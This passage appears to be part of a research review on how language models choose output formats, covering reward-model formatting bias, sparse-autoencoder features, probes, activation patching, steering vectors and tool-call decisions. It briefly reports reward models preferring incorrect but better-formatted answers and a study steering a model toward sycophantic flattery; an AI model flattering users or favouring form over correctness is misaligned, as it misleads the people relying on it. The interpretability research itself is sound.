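If a list scores b more than equally good prose, the odds of a list are multiplied by exp(b/β). If b is three times β, the factor is about 20. A request that led to a list 30% of the time would then do so 90% of the time, and one that led to a list 1% of the time would do so 17% of the time. A format with zero probability stays at zero, so the multiplication can strengthen an existing tendency to use lists but can't create one. The accuracy ceiling for the first request also rises from 70% to 90%, so a format probe could improve without any new information in the activations. The starting point is normally the model after SFT, so the formula doesn't show what SFT created.

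#### Markdown features inside reward models

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, looked for the parts of reward models that respond to formatting. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. An encoder converts the activation h into a longer vector of feature values f, and a decoder reconstructs h from f. Training minimises

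‖h − Dec(f)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute feature values, which drives most of them to zero. Researchers can then examine the texts that activate each feature and often find a recognisable theme.

The experiment went as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in markdown and one in plain text.
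2. For each feature, the researchers averaged the activation over the response and subtracted the plain version's value from the markdown version's.
3. They picked the ten features with the largest and most consistent differences. One responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.
4. They set those features to zero, decoded the result and let the reward model continue from the reconstructed activations.

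They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. The effect of formatting was largest in the Tülu 3 reward model:

| Accuracy of the Tülu 3 reward model | Correct response better formatted | Same formatting | Incorrect response better formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Its own ten features removed | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
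| Features found in another reward model removed | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |

The unmodified Tülu reward model picked the wrong answer about two times in three when that answer had better formatting. Removing its own features reduced the bias but left most of it in place. Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points where formatting favoured the incorrect response and fell by 5.1 points where it favoured the correct one. Using another reward model's features instead overcorrected the bias, and the Tülu model then did slightly better when the incorrect response had the better formatting.

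The autoencoders came from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but their features also worked in reward models built on it. This suggests that pretraining had already produced detectors for markdown symbols and that preference training attached a value to them. This result is the most direct internal evidence for the strengthening hypothesis.

Sun and colleagues' result concerns formatting that is already in the text. A reward model scores a finished response, asterisks included, whereas a chat model that has processed only the prompt "Compare Python and JavaScript" has no asterisks to detect. Most of the top 100 features were in layers 1 to 3, but Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers because the autoencoders reconstructed later ones poorly. A format choice may depend on other features in the middle layers, where Dong and colleagues' length probes performed best.

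### Comparing base and tuned states directly

The released versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 would allow a direct test. Researchers could give the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions the same prompts, with the same mixed-format examples and final token. They would label each version's states by the format of its own sampled responses, then compare each probe with a text baseline and with that version's accuracy ceiling.

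| Measurement | If tuning creates the early choice | If tuning strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of a base-model probe over the text baseline | About zero | Positive |
| Probe trained on base states and tested on tuned states | No better than the text baseline | Better, perhaps after refitting its constants |
| Variety of formats per prompt after tuning | Lower | Lower |

The last measurement can't distinguish between the hypotheses, but it determines how high each probe could score. In the second, a success would be more informative than a failure, because tuning might preserve the base model's information about format but move it to a different direction in activation space, where the old probe would miss it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations to make a behaviour more likely, and transferring one from a tuned model to its base version has the same limitation.

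## Testing whether the encoded format controls the output

A format probe can beat every baseline even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. In most of the models that Ma and Rui tested, an activation predicted the coming rhyme, yet replacing it hardly changed the rhyme. To find out whether the format a probe detects influences the response, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the response's format changes too.

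### Activation patching

Usama and Chang used activation patching to study system prompts. To apply it to output formats, a researcher would choose one prompt that leads to a list and a similar one that leads to prose, then run the model three times:

1. Run the list prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the prose prompt and record the response.
3. Run the prose prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token position with the stored one. The later layers continue from the altered state.

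If the third run produces a list, the replaced activation carried enough information to change the format. Smaller effects show up in the logit z of a formatting token, such as a bullet mark:

recovery = (z_patched − z_prose) / (z_list − z_prose)

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap between the two runs.

A successful patch shows where the information is at that stage, but not where the model computed it. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a component can look important in such a test because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier components.

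At the last prompt token, a patch after the final layer trivially transfers the prediction of the first response token. A patch in an earlier layer is more informative because later layers can still undo the change.

### Steering with a difference of means

Patching transfers everything that distinguishes one run from another, including the topic. Steering instead adds a direction that many prompts have in common. The usual way to find this direction is a difference of means:

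v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is a request, xᵢ⁺ is the same request with a formatting instruction, and h is the activation at the last prompt token in a chosen layer. Averaging over N requests cancels much of what is specific to each one. During a new run, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, introduced this approach for formatting instructions. They paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with versions that also asked for valid JSON. They first scaled v to a unit vector u, then chose the strength separately for each activation:

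c = z̄ − h·u

where z̄ is the average of h·u over the prompts that contain the instruction. If that average is 12 and the current activation is at 3, they add 9u. If the activation is already at 12, they add nothing. The steered activation therefore always has a normal value along u, although its combination with the other dimensions may still be unusual.

They computed the vectors at the last prompt token but applied them at every token position, including those in the response. A successful result therefore doesn't show that the model's state at the last prompt token alone determines the format.

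### Vectors for JSON and bulleted lists

To see what a vector encodes, Stolfo and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix. This shows which tokens the vector would make more likely if it went straight to the output. In Phi-3 Mini, the JSON vector promoted an opening bracket with a brace and the word "JSON", and the bulleted-list vector promoted asterisks and round bullets.

They tested four instruction-tuned models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Their broad format category includes responses in lowercase, without commas or in a particular language. With no written instruction, the models satisfied about 10% of these requirements by accident, and steering raised this to roughly 30%. With a written instruction, the models satisfied 60% to 90% before steering, and steering notably improved the results of two of the four.

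The results for individual formats are more mixed. Before the main test, the researchers looked for a layer where steering improved accuracy and left out the vector if they found none. Without a written instruction, the bullet vector helped in all four models, the JSON vector only in Mistral 7B, and the vector for labelled sections in none. The search used only eight validation examples per instruction, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

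The JSON vector in Phi-3 Mini thus made the right tokens more likely but did not make the model produce valid JSON more often. JSON has to be correct through the last bracket to be valid, so making its opening symbols more likely isn't enough. For bulleted lists, the program also checks that the response has the requested number of bullets, which a vector averaged over many different numbers can't specify. The scores may therefore understate how often steering produced a bulleted list.

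Steering too strongly can ruin the response. A vector for titles in angle brackets sometimes produced strings of repeated brackets, and one for capital letters made a story repeat the same few sentences.

#### The instruction's words in the vector

Vectors for instructions such as "do not use the word fish" often made the forbidden word more likely, because they had captured the mention of the word rather than the ban. Stolfo and colleagues got better results by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

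A format vector could have the same flaw, since only the prompts with a bullet instruction mention bullets. To study a free choice of format, it would be better to compute the vector from ordinary requests that happened to lead to lists or prose.

#### Transfer to base models

Stolfo and colleagues also applied vectors from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to the base versions. The vectors improved accuracy in both, and in the 2B model they worked better than vectors from the base model itself.

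This transfer is only weak evidence that the two models represent a format choice similarly. It fits the hypothesis that tuning strengthens existing format information, because the base model's later layers could evidently use the tuned model's direction. But a vector that directly promotes asterisks would also transfer if both models convert activations into tokens in similar ways.

### Steering that imitates an instruction

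A written instruction also changes a model's activations, so researchers can compare its effect with that of steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same response through a model with and without an instruction in the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference varied greatly in size from token to token. With an instruction to be sycophantic (to flatter the user), it was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could have turned more or less flattering.

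A constant vector doesn't have this pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a small function that sets the strength at each token from the activation itself:

h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

They trained one version to match the activations that a written instruction produces, and another to make the responses that followed the instruction more likely, regardless of the activations. These are the shares of format requirements that the responses met when steering acted in a single layer:

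| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or instruction | 11.9% | 10.6% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| Stolfo and colleagues' method | 29.0% | 39.1% | 19.8% | 30.8% |
| Variable strength, trained on activations | 29.3% | 39.0% | 22.3% | 47.5% |
| Variable strength, trained on responses | 62.8% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 66.1% |
| Written instruction only | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |

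The version trained on responses steered most successfully, even though its training didn't require it to resemble the natural effect of an instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte infer that a single direction can't reproduce what some formatting instructions do. The result also means that steering can produce a format through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

They measured this departure directly for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B:

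relative error = ‖Δ_instruction − Δ_steering‖ / ‖Δ_instruction‖

where each Δ is a change in activations. No steering gives a relative error of 1. In the layer where single-layer steering acted, the error was above 1, so the steered activations were less like those under an instruction than the unsteered ones were. In later layers the error fell below 1, which suggests that the model partly corrected the distortion. Heyman and Vandeputte did not report this measure for formats.

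### One verb, two kinds of response

The closest causal evidence on a choice between two kinds of response concerns tool calls, the structured messages that a model uses to have other software write a file or search the web. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied this choice mainly in Qwen3-8B. The model starts a tool call with a special marker token, so the first response token shows whether it is calling a tool, much as a code fence shows that a response starts with a code block.

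Each prompt described a tool for writing files and gave a template for calling it. The request consisted of a verb, the phrase "the function body in" followed by a file name, and a programming task. The model called the tool when the verb was "write" and responded in ordinary text when it was "discuss". Gong and colleagues used five verbs of each kind and kept 500 pairs of prompts in which changing the verb switched the model's first token. They computed a vector from 300 pairs and tested it on the other 200.

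Patching activations from the "write" runs into the "discuss" runs worked at the verb in early layers and at the last prompt token in later layers. At the input to layer 24 of 36, patching the last prompt token produced a tool call for every held-out prompt.

Steering worked equally well at this point. Adding the average difference between the two kinds of run raised the rate of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the "write" runs lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. Adding this difference increased the marker's logit by 7.39, slightly more than the original gap of 7.17 between the two kinds of prompt.

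A linear probe at the last prompt token could distinguish the two kinds of request in layer 1, with an AUROC above 0.9. But the difference along the steering vector stayed near zero for the first fifteen layers and grew most sharply in layers 20 to 23. Probes in the early layers could therefore predict the call by detecting the verb, well before the state that controls the call had formed. A format probe that succeeds in an early layer may likewise detect only the kind of request.

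The marker is the next token, so the experiment can't tell whether the signal reflects only that the model is about to write the marker or a commitment to a longer plan. A list that follows a lead-in sentence would be a harder test.

#### A default that some requests suppress

One might assume that "write" triggers the tool call. Gong and colleagues found instead that the rest of the prompt already makes a call likely and that verbs such as "discuss" suppress it. They removed parts of the prompt and measured the probability of a call, with neutral verbs such as "handle" for comparison:

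| Contents of the system prompt | Neutral verb | Verb such as "discuss" |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and call template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| No tool description | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| No call template | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| Call template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The call template creates the default, and the tool description makes the model sensitive to the verb.

To find the source of the suppression, they used transcoders, small networks that approximate the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum of features. Across layers 20 to 23, features more active for verbs such as "discuss" contributed about twice as much to the difference between the runs as features more active for "write". Removing the five strongest suppressing features raised the rate of calls in the "discuss" runs from 3.0% to 25.5%, while removing random suppressing features from the same layers gave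 a rate of 2.5%. The five features therefore contribute to the suppression, but most of it remains without them.

Formats might work similarly. If a tuned model writes lists by default and a request for a story suppresses them, the difference between list runs and prose runs would mostly reflect suppression in the prose runs. A study would need to include neutral requests, not just list and prose prompts, to detect this.

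The effect of a verb also depends on which tool the model has. "Review" led to a tool call in 4% of prompts when the tool wrote files, but in 100% when the tool submitted reviews.

#### Inducing a call and preventing one

Gong and colleagues then applied the same vector to long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. In Qwen3-8B, adding the vector produced a call in 70.0% of the turns that would otherwise have been text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. Random vectors of the same length produced no calls and prevented 1.5% of them.

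Random vectors prevented more tool calls in a test on requests that implied a need for a tool without asking for an action. At 1.5 times the normal strength, they prevented between 5.4% and 73.8% of calls, depending on the model. Evidently, a large enough disturbance can stop a model from writing a special marker even if the disturbance doesn't target the choice to call a tool.

In the customer-service conversations, by contrast, random vectors produced no calls in any of the seven models. Making a format appear is therefore generally better evidence than making one disappear. Such a test still needs a random control, because in another test on Qwen3-8B, a random vector at layer 24 produced calls in 18.7% of prompts.

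### Which tool the model calls

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered the choice among 15 tools in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They averaged the last-token activations of two or three requests for each tool and subtracted one average from another. They then added 0.7 times the difference to a new request's activation, just once, before the model wrote anything. The prompt ended with the start of a JSON tool call, so the next word was the tool's name.

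In eight tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this steering switched the call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of 210 held-out pairs. Without it, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs.

These experiments changed the output of the last layer, which affects only the first response token. Later tokens attend to earlier positions through the inputs to each layer, so they never receive a change made after the last layer. Four of the tools had names beginning with "get", and none of the eight models could be steered from one of them to another, because the first token was already the same. At most 165 of the 210 pairs could therefore be switched, and the three most successful models switched 161 to 163.

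A vector that changes only the next token can change an entire tool name, because the rest of the name follows from the first token. A bullet vector could work the same way, because once the model has written a bullet mark, it will usually continue with a list, whether or not the end-of-prompt state contained a plan for one.

#### Removing the direct effect on tokens

To see whether steering did more than raise the score of the tool's name, Wu and colleagues compared it with an *output direction*, which they built from the output weights of the tool names. For a unit output direction o, they removed the overlap,

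v′ = v − (v·o)o

and scaled the remainder to the original length. In the last layer, the output direction worked at least as well as the steering vector. In the middle layers of three models, the steering vector switched more calls.

They then removed the vector's overlap with the output directions of all fifteen tools. In the middle layers where steering had its greatest advantage, 92% to 100% of the switches remained. In the last layer, at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched. The vector therefore affects the choice of tool through later computation when applied in the middle layers, but only through the token's score when applied in the last layer.

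Steering never switched the model between the near-synonyms *send_email* and *send_message*, whose vectors were almost parallel. Vectors for bulleted lists and numbered steps may be just as hard to separate. Wu and colleagues tried to change the output format by steering and failed, so steering that works for tools may not work for formats.

### From steering to ordinary use

Even when steering reliably produces lists, the model may not use the same direction when it chooses a list by itself. The vector may directly promote bullet marks, or it may push activations into a range that no ordinary prompt produces. Different controls address these possibilities:

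| Alternative explanation | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The vector directly promotes bullet marks | Remove its overlap with the output weights of formatting tokens, then steer in a middle layer | Lists still appear |
| Any large disturbance changes the format | Add random vectors of the same length | The format stays the same |
| The steered activations are abnormal | Limit the change to values that occur in ordinary runs, and check that the text is coherent | Lists appear within that range |
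| The model doesn't normally use this direction | In an ordinary run, change only the value along the vector to its usual value for the other format | The format changes |

The first control shows only whether later layers contribute, because any vector that causes a list must eventually make a bullet mark likely. Researchers should also read the steered responses. A bullet in front of an ordinary paragraph suggests that the vector promoted the symbol, whereas an introductory sentence followed by several short, parallel items suggests that it affected how the response was organised.

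Steered activations can be abnormal even when the response is coherent, since Heyman and Vandeputte found that later layers can partly correct a distortion. Matching the average value along the vector, as Stolfo and colleagues did, helps but leaves the other dimensions unchecked. Comparing the steered activations with those from unsteered responses in the same format would check more of these dimensions.

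Gong and colleagues ran a test similar to the last one in the table. In the "discuss" runs, they replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 20 to 23 at the last prompt token with those from the "write" runs. The model then made tool calls for 95.0% of the prompts. When they restored only the original value along the steering vector, the rate fell to 0%. When they restored everything except that value, the rate was 99.5%.

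This is good evidence that the verb's natural effect passes through the identified direction, at least for these prompts. It is stronger evidence than steering alone because the change came from the model's own computation on a closely matched prompt. Once a format study has a vector for the difference between lists and prose, it could run the same test with requests that lead to each.

### Information that the model doesn't act on

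A property can be easy to decode even when the model's behaviour doesn't follow it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models answer tasks without tools, and labelled a tool as necessary for each task the model failed. A linear probe at the last prompt token predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

The models nevertheless called tools far too often. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

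Sun and colleagues' result supports the claim that a model's activations contain information about whether it would fail without a tool. This is narrower than their conclusion that models already know when they need one. Some of this information may come from the wording of the tasks, since the hard ones include arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented entities. The probe still worked within each difficulty level, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.96, but a text baseline would show how much the wording contributes.

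The equivalent mistake for formats would be to label each request with the format that suits it best. A probe trained on those labels might correctly predict that a table suits a comparison of two phones, even though the model then writes four paragraphs.

### Supplying the opening words

Researchers can also leave the activations unchanged and write the first words of the response, which the model then continues. This technique is called prefilling. Sun and colleagues used their probe to choose between two openings. If the probe predicted that the model could solve the problem without a tool, the response began "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it began with a statement that a tool was necessary. This reduced tool calls by 38% on average, and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

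The prompt was the same with and without the supplied sentence, so the model's state at the end of the prompt was also the same. That state therefore did not make a tool call inevitable for many tasks. The two Llama models sometimes called a tool even after a sentence that ruled it out. Sun and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction following, but a strong commitment to calling a tool could also explain it.

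A stricter version supplied the beginning of a boxed answer or of the tool call, which restored control over the Llama models. This version is less informative about commitment because the researchers had already written the start of the format. Supplying an opening bullet mark would have the same problem.

Wu and colleagues also supplied a tool's name without steering, and the model adapted the rest of the call to that tool in much the same way as after steering. The name alone could therefore explain the adapted arguments, so they don't show that steering changed a plan for the whole call.

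#### Openings the model would write itself

A change of format after a supplied opening doesn't by itself rule out commitment. Suppose a model responds to a request with "Sure" followed by a list 97% of the time, and with "Well" followed by prose the other 3%. Supplying "Well" produces prose every time, but the model may still count as committed to a list under the definition used here, because it rarely chooses that opening itself.

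Openings the model often writes on its own are more informative. If "Sure", "Here are" and "There are several" are all common and lead to lists, the format doesn't depend on which one the model samples. If "Sure" leads to lists but "There are several" leads to prose, the sampled opening helps determine the format, so the model had not committed to one by the end of the prompt.

Even a format that survives every common opening need not depend on the end-of-prompt state, since the model can attend to the request again when it reaches the first bullet. Combining a supplied opening with activation patching would test this:

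1. Find pairs of similar requests where one leads to a list and the other to prose after the same lead-in, such as "There are several things to consider."
2. Run the prose request, but replace its end-of-prompt state in the middle layers with the state from the list request.
3. Supply the lead-in and let the model continue.
4. Repeat the test with a state from a different prose request, to measure the effect of patching itself.

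Fixing the lead-in removes any effect of the patch on the first response token. If the response still changes from prose to a list, the end-of-prompt state influenced a format that begins several tokens later. If it stays prose, the model probably relies on the request or the lead-in instead. This distinction matters because a patch may affect only what comes next. Han and colleagues' exploratory patches often changed the next name but almost never the final answer.
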